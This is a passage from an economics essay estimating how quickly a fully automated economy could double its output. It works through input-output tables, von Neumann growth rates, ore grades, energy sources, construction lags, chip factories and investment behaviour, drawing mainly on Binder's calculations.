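That is really a payback time, because it leaves out what the new capital would produce. If each new machine started work at once, the stock would double in ln 2 / (2.6/5.4), or about 1.4 years. But some of the output has to replace worn-out capital. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and buildings 2 to 4 per cent. If half the stock is equipment losing 15 per cent and half is buildings losing 3 per cent, the average loss is 9 per cent:

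$$\frac{\ln 2}{2.6/5.4 - 0.09} \approx 1.8\ \text{years}$$

So compounding and wear nearly cancel out, and two years is a reasonable doubling time to infer from the ratio. Wages have a larger effect. According to Forethought, labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital goods. If workers received half of the value added and spent it all on consumer goods, the capital would take 4.6 years to double.

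Forethought assumes that robots would cost less than workers and that factories would run day and night. It then applies its factor of two to four for AI management, which shortens the doubling time to a year or less. That factor is far larger than the gain that plants could get by copying today's best plants. The note's appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings in the real world, partly because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

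The ratio is also flawed in what it counts. The $2.6 trillion includes goods such as cheese and medicines, which can't be used to build a factory, and the $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. If the factories doubled and the power stations didn't, many of the new factories would stand idle. A better estimate has to account for what each industry needs from the others.

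### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record those needs. In 1945, he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. American military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union. The Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the latest detailed tables cover 2017.

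John von Neumann, who imagined the self-copying machine in a sea of spare parts, also worked out the fastest steady rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. The calculation starts from the fact that every product has to go somewhere:

$$x = Ax + B\frac{dx}{dt} + Dx + c$$

Here *x* lists what each industry produces in a year. The matrix *A* gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. *B* gives the goods each industry has to hold as capital per dollar of yearly output, such as the presses in a car factory. Multiplying *B* by the growth in output therefore gives the new capital the economy needs. *D* gives the goods that replace worn-out capital each year, and *c* is what households consume. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out foreign trade, so the economy has to make everything itself.

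To find the fastest growth rate, we set consumption to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate *g*:

$$(I - A - D)\,x = g\,B\,x$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The left side is what remains after the economy has used up its materials and replaced its worn-out capital. The right side is the capital it needs to grow at rate *g*.

Invented figures for an economy with two industries illustrate how this works. One industry makes machinery, the other makes power, and robots do all the work at no cost.

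| Per dollar of yearly output | Machinery industry | Power industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery used up as parts | $0.40 | None |
| Power used | $0.20 | None |
| Machinery held as capital | $0.50 | $2.50 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 million of machinery a year. It needs $20 million of power to do so. The machinery industry then holds $50 million of machines, and the power industry also holds $50 million, because power takes so much equipment to produce. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, the $100 million of new machinery divides into $40 million of parts, $10 million of replacements and $50 million of additional capital:

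$$g = \frac{100 - 40 - 10}{50 + 50} = 0.5\ \text{a year}$$

This rate is continuously compounded, so the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 years. If power were free, the machinery industry would need only its own $50 million of machines and could grow at a rate of 1.1 a year, doubling in under eight months. The power industry accounts for a sixth of total output but reduces the possible growth rate by more than half.

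The economist Robin Hanson gives a much shorter doubling time in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He writes that factories usually double capital in a few weeks to a few months, so an economy with substitutes for almost all factory workers could double every month or so. He may be looking at too small a part of production. In the example, the machinery industry ships goods worth as much as its own equipment every six months, but most of those goods are parts, replacements or equipment for the power industry.

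With hundreds of industries, a computer has to find the maximum growth rate and the one mix of industries that can sustain it. Today's economy has a different mix, so it would at first grow more slowly, as would an economy with too many power stations and too few machine factories.

### Results for the American economy

Binder solves the equation for 398 American industries. The capital includes the public roads, water systems and power stations that private firms need, which raise the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The next table shows the results for the four levels of utilisation, from current hours to running every machine all week. "Central" means robots at $30,000 each and Binder's middle estimate of the computing they need.

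| Utilisation | Growth rate, free labour | Growth rate, central costs | Doubling time, central costs | Doubling time, ten times the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

Robots and computers slow growth only a little because they are cheap compared with the wages they replace. One $30,000 robot does the work of about four people who each cost $70,000 a year, so a firm needs about 10 cents' worth of robots for every dollar it used to spend each year on physical labour. Data centres add about 5 cents for every dollar of wages for any kind of work.

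The last column is closer to the robots of 2026. A $100,000 humanoid that runs 6,000 hours a year at half human speed does the work of one and a half people, so a firm would need about 95 cents' worth of robots per dollar of wages. If such machines could do every physical job, the economy could still double in about two years at current hours, even if computing also cost ten times Binder's estimate. An automated economy could therefore grow fast even if its robots were a poor investment for a single buyer. This result doesn't cover jobs that robots can't do at any speed, because the table assumes there are none.

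In a comment under the username djbinder, Binder accepts that growth could slow considerably if AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, but he expects costs to fall before long.

The fastest-growing economy would look very different from today's. The table compares shares of output.

| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4 |
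| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6 |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3 |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

The first six industries now produce about a tenth of American output and would produce more than six-tenths in an automated economy. These shares use today's prices, which would change a great deal, so they are only a rough guide to which industries would have to expand most.

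The result does not seem to depend on conditions peculiar to the United States. Binder repeats the calculation for 18 rich countries, with free labour, current hours and only 45 industries. The doubling time is 1.8 years for Germany and one year for France. The average is 1.3 years, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data look unreliable. The United States also takes 1.3 years by this method, compared with 1.1 years in the detailed tables, so grouping industries together makes growth look slower. The 18 countries do not include China, which makes nearly all the world's humanoids.

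All these figures assume full automation. They estimate how fast machines could multiply if machines could do all the work, not when or whether that will happen. Vasco Grilo made this point in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, his repost of an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026). He thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder thinks economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and concedes that they may be right. A table of what industries bought in 2017 can't show whether full automation will happen.

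### Poorer ores

An economy that doubled every year would soon have to mine much worse deposits. Copper is probably the most serious constraint among the metals used in bulk. Average ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Halving the grade means crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes about twice the equipment.

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. A second copy of the world's buildings and machines would therefore need about as much again. By the time the economy was ten times its present size, miners might be working ore with 0.15 per cent copper, which would take 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as today. Below about 0.1 per cent, most copper atoms are inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

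Even so, copper would hardly slow growth before that point, because copper mines are such a small part of the economy's capital. The next table shows the doubling time at emergency utilisation if mines needed more equipment per unit of output. With no extra equipment, the doubling time is 0.88 years.

| Extra mining equipment | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | Oil and gas only | All mining and drilling |
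|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.88 years | 0.95 years | 1.0 years |
| 5x | 0.89 years | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 10x | 0.90 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 20x | 0.92 years | 3.0 years | 4.2 years |

The calculation also keeps the amount of copper in each product the same, although manufacturers could often use another material, such as aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Iron is so abundant that mines would need at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy ten times as large.

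Some rarer elements, such as dysprosium, look worse. Dysprosium keeps powerful magnets working at high temperatures, but it occurs mixed with other rare earths. To get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted material. Binder estimates that this could require seven times as much equipment in an economy ten times as large. Designers could use ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so robots' motors would be heavier or weaker.

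### Oil and what could replace it

Oil is a harder limit because people burn most of it. They have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that about a third of past consumption went into building the capital that exists now. Building the same amount again would take about 500 billion barrels, or 700 billion to a trillion including fuel for everything else during the build-up. Building an economy five times as large would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels, roughly twice what is left.

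At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that size in a little over two years. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer. Factories can also turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. But burning that much fossil fuel would do enormous damage to the climate, so the economy would probably have to switch to electricity.

For this case, Binder assumes that electricity replaces all fossil fuels and that a single source supplies all of it, and considers each source in turn. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so total electricity demand rises by only 42 per cent. The table gives growth rates at emergency utilisation.

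| Power source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

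The solar figures are optimistic in including only four hours of storage, which would not last through a night. Factories could shut down after dark, but they would lose the benefit of running around the clock. A mixture of solar, wind, nuclear and some gas would work better than any one source, though it would need transmission lines that the calculation leaves out.

Energy can limit growth even if nothing else does. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on such panels would take at least 10 × ln 2 days, or about seven days, to double, because the panels could not multiply faster than that.

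Binder calculates an energy payback time of about 1.6 years for utility-scale solar power built by current methods. This includes the energy used throughout the supply chain but assumes that the factories already exist. An economy powered this way therefore could not double in less than about 1.1 years, even if it didn't have to build the factories.

### Waiting for buildings to open

So far, every new factory has started work the moment its parts were ready. Real factories take months or years to build, and the delay costs more the faster the economy grows. If an economy has one kind of capital, each unit produces *a* units of new capital a year, and every unit takes *L* years to come into use, the growth rate is:

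$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

Capital that comes into use today was produced by the economy of *L* years ago, which was smaller than today's by a factor of *e* to the power *gL*. If *a* is 0.8 and the lag is half a year, the growth rate is about 0.59, because an economy growing at that rate was 74 per cent of its present size six months ago, and 74 per cent of 0.8 is 0.59. The doubling time rises from 0.87 years with no lag to 1.2 years. With a two-year lag, it would be 1.8 years.

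Lags also reduce the benefit of better technology. Doubling *a* to 1.6 would double the growth rate of an economy without lags, but would multiply it by only 1.65 with a half-year lag and 1.44 with a two-year lag. An economy that already grows quickly therefore gains more from faster construction than a slow-growing one.

The lag in the formula is shorter than the construction time. If a factory takes a year to build and the builders use materials at a steady pace, the first steel is installed a year before the factory is finished and the last machines just before the end, so the average lag is six months. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most structures in three to six months, which would give average lags of two to three months.

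For the main results, Binder uses a longer lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment, includes robot costs, and doubles the equipment needed for mining and drilling. The economy would then grow at a rate of 0.59 a year at emergency utilisation, doubling in 1.2 years, and 0.95 a year at 168 hours a week, doubling in nine months. At current hours, doubling would take about a year and a half.

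The doubled mining equipment is supposed to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels as well as poorer ores, and it is too small for that. It reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70, whereas a switch to solar panels and batteries reduces it to 0.45 or less. Structures and equipment each make up about half of the capital, so Binder's lags average roughly 0.3 years. Putting that lag and the solar figures into the formula gives:

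| Starting point, at emergency utilisation | Growth rate without lags | With a 0.3-year lag | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's main case | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Solar and batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Solar and batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.1 years |

In his August article, Binder also says that an electrified economy at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. So an economy that didn't use fossil fuels would take much longer to double than the 1.2 years in the main results. Relying on nuclear power could make the doubling time longer than relying on solar, since reactors usually take far longer to build than the average structure.

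### Whether chip factories would hold everything back

Every robot needs computing, and chip factories are among the slowest and most expensive factories to build, so some critics of fast-growth forecasts expect them to be the main bottleneck. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips would make up only a small part of the capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip factories at the same time.

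The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose chip factories make up 2 per cent of the economy's capital and have an average lag of three years, while the economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. Demand for chip factories in three years will be *e* to the power 1.8, or about six, times today's, so the economy must invest six times as much in them now as it would without the lag. This is equivalent to chip factories making up 12 per cent of its capital instead of 2, which would slow growth by roughly a tenth.

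But the tables might understate how much capital chip factories need. The official capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, and Binder gives each detailed industry the average for its broad industry. So a chip factory full of lithography machines appears to need no more equipment per dollar of output than a factory that assembles thermostats. Binder accepts that a chip bottleneck could be "hidden within a larger sector" and says he has not investigated it in detail.

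A model of this kind also assumes that any industry can expand if it gets enough machinery and materials. It leaves out shortages of know-how, such as the unwritten settings that Lee thinks would take decades to rediscover. Such shortages could keep the most advanced lithography machines scarce for years, whatever their share of the economy's capital. Robot makers could use older chips, which are easier to make in quantity but use more power for the same amount of computing.

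### Production methods chosen for cheap labour

The calculation's most obvious weakness is that it keeps methods fixed. Every industry goes on using its 2017 mix of materials and equipment, which firms chose when labour was expensive and capital cheap. In a robot economy, labour would be cheap and capital expensive, so Binder expects growth to be considerably faster once firms can change their methods, even without new technology.

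The safest saving comes from leaving out things that only people need. An automated mining company has no use for an office block, a payroll department or staff lunches, and its trucks don't need cabs. Removing these raises the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.68 to 0.88. Both figures assume that governments remove all permit delays and that builders match the fastest times on record.

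Firms could also buy equipment that costs less and wears out sooner. Suppose the lathe factory can choose between a $100,000 machine tool that lasts 30 years and a $75,000 one that lasts five. The yearly cost of each is roughly its price times the sum of the interest rate and the share of the machine that wears out each year.

| | 30-year machine, $100,000 | 5-year machine, $75,000 |
|---|---|---|
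| Yearly cost at 5% interest | $8,300 | $18,750 |
| Yearly cost if capital earns 80% a year | $83,300 | $75,000 |

At today's interest rates, the durable machine is much cheaper to own than the flimsy one, but the flimsy one would be cheaper if money invested elsewhere earned 80 per cent a year. An economy that doubled every year would be a billion times larger after 30 years, so hardly anyone would pay extra today for a machine that would still work then.

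How far engineers could take this is uncertain. A foundation has to bear the weight of the building even if the owner plans to demolish it soon. Binder's upper limits for each type of equipment are estimates by the AI system Claude and are not based on measurements.

An automated economy could also save capital by using more labour. In Binder's estimate, a robot and its computing would cost about 8 per cent of today's wage for the same work. At that price, it would make sense for five robots to do by hand what one expensive machine does now. Old production records are the best evidence that this is possible. With free labour, the American economy could have grown more than twice as fast in 1947 as in 2017, because it used less capital per unit of output in 1947. Over the following seventy years, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised both output per worker and the capital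 needed for each product.

Binder tests this by letting firms choose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for making 97 products that have changed little enough to compare. A firm that picks an old method must take everything that went with it, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses 1972 construction and 1972 law firms. The comparison is most convincing for products that statisticians count in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. For the others, it depends on adjusting old prices for inflation.

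| Methods, at emergency utilisation with fast construction | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months |
| Old methods for products in physical units, without things for people | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old methods for all 97 products, with better management and cheaper equipment as well | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

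The second and fourth rows are the most believable, since they rely on leaving out things that firms plainly would not need or on things that firms have already done. But all five rows assume fossil fuels at today's extraction costs. With power from current solar panels instead, an economy without offices could grow at a rate of only 0.48 a year even if everything could be built instantly, so its doubling time would be about 17 months. Most of the gain from better factory methods would be lost unless the panels also became much cheaper to make.

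*The AI Industrial Explosion* outlines solar panels made of thin plastic film and designed to last a year. They have two layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light well even in very thin layers. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line included, such a system might generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After including the factories and delays, Binder estimates that the energy supply could double every few weeks. Nobody has yet produced the perovskite cells at the scale this would require, and the storage depends on a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The estimate also covers only the energy supply, so robots, chips or machine tools could take much longer to double.

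### Who would buy the output, and what would double

In the economy that grows fastest, households buy almost nothing. Mines buy excavators, steelworks buy ore, and machine makers buy steel. The growth continues for as long as the owners of the mines and factories want more of them. It doesn't require households to want twice as many cars each year, so Hammond's objection about demand is weaker here than it may seem.

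They would need a reason to want the factories. They might expect to switch the factories to making consumer goods later, or fear that a rival company or country would outgrow them. If neither motive were strong enough, they would consume more and growth would be slower. Binder calculates a doubling time of 20 months at a reinvestment rate of one half.

The doubling refers to physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines. Binder does not convert this into gross domestic product, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse as machines became plentiful. The tables are in dollars, but the growth rate does not depend on the prices in them as long as each industry makes one uniform product. If the price of power doubled in the two-industry example, each dollar of machinery would need $0.40 of power instead of $0.20, but each dollar of power would need only $1.25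 of machines instead of $2.50. The two changes cancel, and the economy still grows at a rate of 0.5.

If every industry doubles at the same time, total output doubles however we weigh steel against electricity. The weights would matter for a whole country, where the automated industries might double while the number of teachers and nurses stayed the same. Its gross domestic product could then rise much more slowly than its output of steel, machines and weapons.

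## From today's economy to an automated one: investment, delays and the order of growth

An economy can double every year or two only if it already consists mostly of builders, machine makers, steelworks and mines. Rich countries today mostly produce services and consumer goods, so after full automation they would first have to build up these industries. Binder estimates that American electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. The first doubling would be only a little faster than China's growth in the 2000s. It could take much longer, because Binder assumes that somebody plans the whole build-up perfectly and that nobody forbids any of it.

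### Why growth starts slowly

The imaginary economy with only a machinery industry and a power industry can grow at 50 per cent a year only if it divides its machines equally between the two. Suppose it has $100 million of machines and has put $90 million of them into the power industry, where most of the power goes to households. The other $10 million of machines make $20 million of machinery a year, of which $8 million goes back into the machinery industry as parts and $10 million replaces machines that wear out. That leaves $2 million for expansion, so the economy starts by growing at 2 per cent a year.

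The owners also can't put the whole $2 million into making more machinery. Each extra dollar of machines in that industry will use 40 cents of power a year, which takes another dollar of machines to generate, so they have to split the $2 million evenly. If households keep using the same amount of power, the machinery industry's machines after *t* years, in millions of dollars, are:

$$M = 8 + 2e^{0.5t}$$

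The machinery industry doubles in 3.6 years. Power output takes 7.7 years to double the first time, 2.2 years the second and 1.7 years the third, and its doubling time eventually settles at 1.4 years. The technology stays the same throughout, and only the share of machines that make other machines changes.

Running machines for longer hours helps most at the beginning. If the machinery industry had enough power to run its machines for twice as many hours, its output would rise to $40 million and its need for parts to $16 million. If wear stayed at $10 million, it would have $14 million left for expansion instead of $2 million.

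### A small automated sector in a large economy

Investors would not have to convert the whole economy at once. They could set up a separate group of mines, factories and power stations, have robots do all the work there, and reinvest everything the group produced. Let *K* be the capital of this automated sector, *g* its own growth rate, *Y* the yearly output of the rest of the economy and *i* the share of that output that investors put into the sector. Its capital then grows by:

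$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + iY$$

If *Y* stays constant and the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is:

$$K = \frac{iY}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as everything else. If producing a dollar of output a year takes *v* dollars of capital, that happens when *K* equals *vY*, or after:

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gv}{i}\right)$$

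Binder estimates this at about five years if investors supply 13 per cent of output, and about twelve years if they supply 0.1 per cent. Using round figures of 0.6 for *g* and 3 for *v* (roughly the American capital-to-output ratio) gives 4.5 and 12.5 years.

The size of the investment matters little, because the sector soon earns far more than it receives in investment. Investing a tenth as much delays the doubling by at most 3.8 years (ln 10 / 0.6). The sector's own growth rate matters more. If *g* were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the doubling would take 6.9 years at the higher investment and 22.7 years at the lower.

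The value of 3 for *v* is pessimistic. A sector that adds 60 per cent a year to its capital out of its own production needs capital worth at most 1/0.6 years of output, or about 1.7. With that figure, the doubling at 13 per cent investment would take 3.6 years.

Other parts of the formula are too optimistic. Private investment in the United States is about 18 per cent of output, including 13 points for structures, equipment and housing. Much of that replaces worn-out capital. If the automated sector took all of it, roads and factories elsewhere would decay, and *Y* would fall instead of staying constant. The formula also assumes that the sector grows at its full rate from the first dollar invested. A small sector would have to buy most of its steel and machine tools from outside, and its purchases would push up their prices.

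### The shares in dollars

American output is about $31 trillion a year. The table uses 0.6 for *g* and 3 for *v*.

| Share of output invested | Dollars a year | Time until output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | $4 trillion | 4.5 years |
| 5% | $1.6 trillion | 6.0 years |
| 1% | $310 billion | 8.7 years |
| 0.1% | $31 billion | 12.5 years |

Companies already spend sums of this size on AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026, about 2.4 per cent of American output. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine American and Chinese companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

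Nearly all of that money goes into data centres, which would make up only about half a per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy. Far less is spent on robots. If the roughly 54,000 humanoids of 2026 sell for $24,000 each, Unitree's average price in 2025, buyers will spend $1.3 billion on them, or 0.004 per cent of American output. All robot makers together earn tens of billions of dollars a year, close to the figure in the table's last row.

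The data-centre boom is still evidence that investors can raise enormous sums quickly for equipment they expect to be profitable. The four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. But companies can't always spend the money. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

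Whole countries have invested far more than 13 per cent of their output. China has invested more than 40 per cent for about two decades, peaking at around 47 per cent in 2011. The United States spent about 40 per cent of its output on the Second World War in 1943 and 1944. People can therefore give up that much consumption, at least for some years. But the United States couldn't match China's rate next year just by finding the money, because businesses such as restaurants and insurance companies can't make turbines.

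### A plan for 71 industries

To estimate how fast the mix of industries could change, Binder models 71 American industries separately. At every moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. The planner can leave a factory idle so that others can use its steel and power, but can't make any industry produce more than its equipment allows. New equipment has to come from what remains after industries have used their materials, replaced worn-out capital and supplied households. In the basic version, household consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels. Taking apart existing buildings and machines for reuse would save only a few months.

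The planner also needs a goal, such as the most electricity or the most shoes. Over a long enough period, the choice makes little difference to most of the plan. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 15 years' time would spend most of those years building steelworks, power stations and machine factories, then switch to shoe factories near the end. A planner who wanted electricity would do nearly the same until the last few years. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey takes the motorway even if it isn't on the direct route. With only two years, the shoe planner would build shoe factories straight away, so the theorem hardly applies to a government that needs a particular weapon next spring.

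The model's planner aims for the largest possible economy with the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery and metals come first and double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer, and energy is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and takes a lot of capital to expand. Since everything else needs energy, its output is a reasonable measure of the size of the economy.

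The table shows how many years after full automation energy output reaches each multiple of today's level, assuming new equipment starts work as soon as its parts are ready.

| Scenario | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and computing, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| $30,000 robots and central computing costs, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| The same costs, with equipment running day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

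Paying for the robots adds only a few months. Running equipment around the clock saves about two years, for the same reason as in the two-industry economy.

In the last scenario, the economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. After a surge in demand, component makers could plausibly supply parts for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030, so the scenario's pace is not drastically faster than they could manage. Manufacturing employs a small share of all workers, so robots would not be the scarcest equipment for long.

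### Delays and saving

If new buildings and machines take 0.3 to 0.5 years on average to come into use, the first doubling of energy takes about four years instead of 2.4, even with equipment running day and night. The next table adds limits on the share of output the economy invests, including investment to replace worn-out capital.

| Years until energy output reaches | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
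|---|---|---|---|
| 2x, investing half of output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 2x, investing 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 4x, investing half of output | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| 4x, investing 30% | 6.6 | 8.5 | Over 10 |

Investing half of output with a half-year delay, the most useful case to remember, doubles energy in 4.3 years and doubles it again in another 2.3. Investing more than about 70 per cent would not speed up this growth, because the machine makers and builders could not expand any faster.

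A first doubling in 4.3 years means average growth of about 17.5 per cent a year. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI systems, gives two records for comparison. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2 per cent a year at its peak, and China's electricity production grew by an average of 14.2 per cent a year from 2004 to 2007, a pace that doubles production in 5.2 years. China did this with human workers and by copying technology from other countries, but an automated economy would also be using existing technology. The first doubling therefore requires growth modestly faster than these records, while the second requires 35 per cent a year, which no large economy has come near.

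The United States would start from a much weaker position than China did, since its power capacity grew by only 3.1 per cent in the year to September 2026. It would also have to adopt night shifts everywhere at once. If working hours stayed as they are, a half-year delay would probably lengthen the first doubling to about six years. The model also uses the industries of 2017, including their fossil fuels, and switching to solar power would slow growth further. But companies would presumably have built many robots, power stations and machine factories before automation was complete, which would shorten the remaining work.

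Investing 30 per cent of output is also more than Americans do now. If 80 per cent of output went to consumption, roughly the share today, the first doubling would take just under six years with no delay and probably more than seven with a half-year delay.

Whether people would save more depends partly on how much they value consuming now. Economists often describe the choice with a formula that *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies to an economy that has already reached the right mix:

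$$\text{chosen growth rate} = \frac{g - \rho}{\eta}$$

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. Estimates of *η* range from about 1 to 2. If *g* is 0.59, *ρ* is 0.1 and *η* is 1.5, people reinvest a little over half of what they could, and output doubles every 2.1 years. If they fear a war or another disaster that could wipe out their savings, *ρ* is higher. With *ρ* at 0.2 and *η* at 2, output doubles every 3.6 years.

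The formula treats a country as one person, although automation would change who receives the income. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers saving and leaves the economy with less capital. Caballero (2026), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assumes instead that income moves to owners who save much of it, which makes further investment easier.

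When wages fall as a share of income, the effect on national saving depends on whether workers or owners save more. Suppose wages fall from 60 to 30 per cent of income. If workers save 5 per cent of their income and owners save 40 per cent, national saving rises from 19 to 29.5 per cent of income. If workers save 30 per cent for retirement and owners, mostly retired people, save 5 per cent, national saving falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent. The first case looks more likely because rich owners of large companies save a lot today, but a government that taxed robots and gave people the proceeds to spend would move the economy towards the second.

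### Investors who wait

A planner knows in advance that the steelworks, the power station and the robot factory will each be ready when the others need it, while a private investor has to guess. An investor who builds a steelworks before anyone has built the machine factories may go bankrupt, even if both would have been profitable together.

Caballero models a version of this problem in which an economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. To move from the low level to the high one, investors must first overestimate their returns, which raises share prices and investment; correct pricing of AI companies is not enough. If investors have installed enough capital by the time they discover their mistake, share prices fall but the economy stays at the high level. Otherwise, the transition fails. At the high level, workers earn more than before, although they receive a smaller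 share of income.

Binder expects capital to flood in without any such mistake, because the returns would be obvious. That is reasonable if a robot earns back its price in six weeks, but less so for a power station that will be profitable only if hundreds of other projects go ahead. Binder's calculation also starts from full automation, whereas Caballero's investors are still finding out what AI is worth.

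Current investment suggests that companies expect a large economic change, but one much smaller than an economy that doubles every two years. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms spent on capital in 2025 and a forecast of roughly double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion. Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment projected through 2027. Jessica Wachter said in a conference call with The Capitol Forum that this would affect the whole economy about as much each year as the information technology boom of the 1990s. She was describing the pessimistic case, in which AI stops improving after the investment already under way.

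Investors may also wait because next year's machines will be better. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that fast progress makes equipment obsolete, so investors demand a higher return before they buy. With realistic running costs, the $30,000 robot costs $80,000 installed and pays for itself in 17 months, so it earns about $56,000 a year. If robot prices fall by 30 per cent a year and money earns 5 per cent interest, waiting a year saves only $13,000, so the buyer should go ahead. The $100,000 robot costs $150,000 installed and takes 4.5 years to pay for itself, so it earns about $33,000 a year. Waiting a year would save $37,500, which is more than the robot would earn in that time, so the buyer should wait.

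If every buyer waits, manufacturers sell fewer robots and prices may not fall as expected. Governments could break this deadlock with large orders, as they did for aircraft and synthetic rubber in wartime. A company could also break it by buying robots for its own factories, as BYD is doing.

### Prices, interest rates and jobs during the build-up

In the first years, most people would notice shortages before abundance. Binder expects investors to outbid everybody else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. The model's planner protects households by keeping their consumption constant, but a market would not. For example, a family that wanted a new roof would compete for builders with a company that expected to double its money in two years.

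High prices would also prompt some of the investment that a planner would order. Suppose the original lathe factory, with its ten machinists, sells $3 million of lathes a year, spends $1.2 million on steel, parts and power, and pays $800,000 in wages. If the price of lathes rises by half and the factory's costs stay the same, its surplus rises from $1 million to $2.5 million. The owners then have a strong reason to start a night shift and build a second factory. But buyers pay more for lathes, so their projects take longer to pay back. Prices also respond to existing shortages, whereas the planner starts building years ahead. Makers of turbines and transformers already had backlogs of several years before any such boom.

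Interest rates would rise for the same reason. If a factory earned 50 per cent a year, few people would lend to a homebuyer at 6 per cent. In Caballero's model too, interest rates rise during the transition and fall only once capital is plentiful. Expensive mortgages would help growth by freeing builders to work on factories, but they would make it harder to buy a house. Government debt would also become a problem. The United States government owes about as much as the country produces in a year, so if interest rates rose by ten percentage points, its yearly interest bill would eventually rise by about a tenth of national output. Higher tax revenue might cover that once output had doubled, but not in the first year or two.

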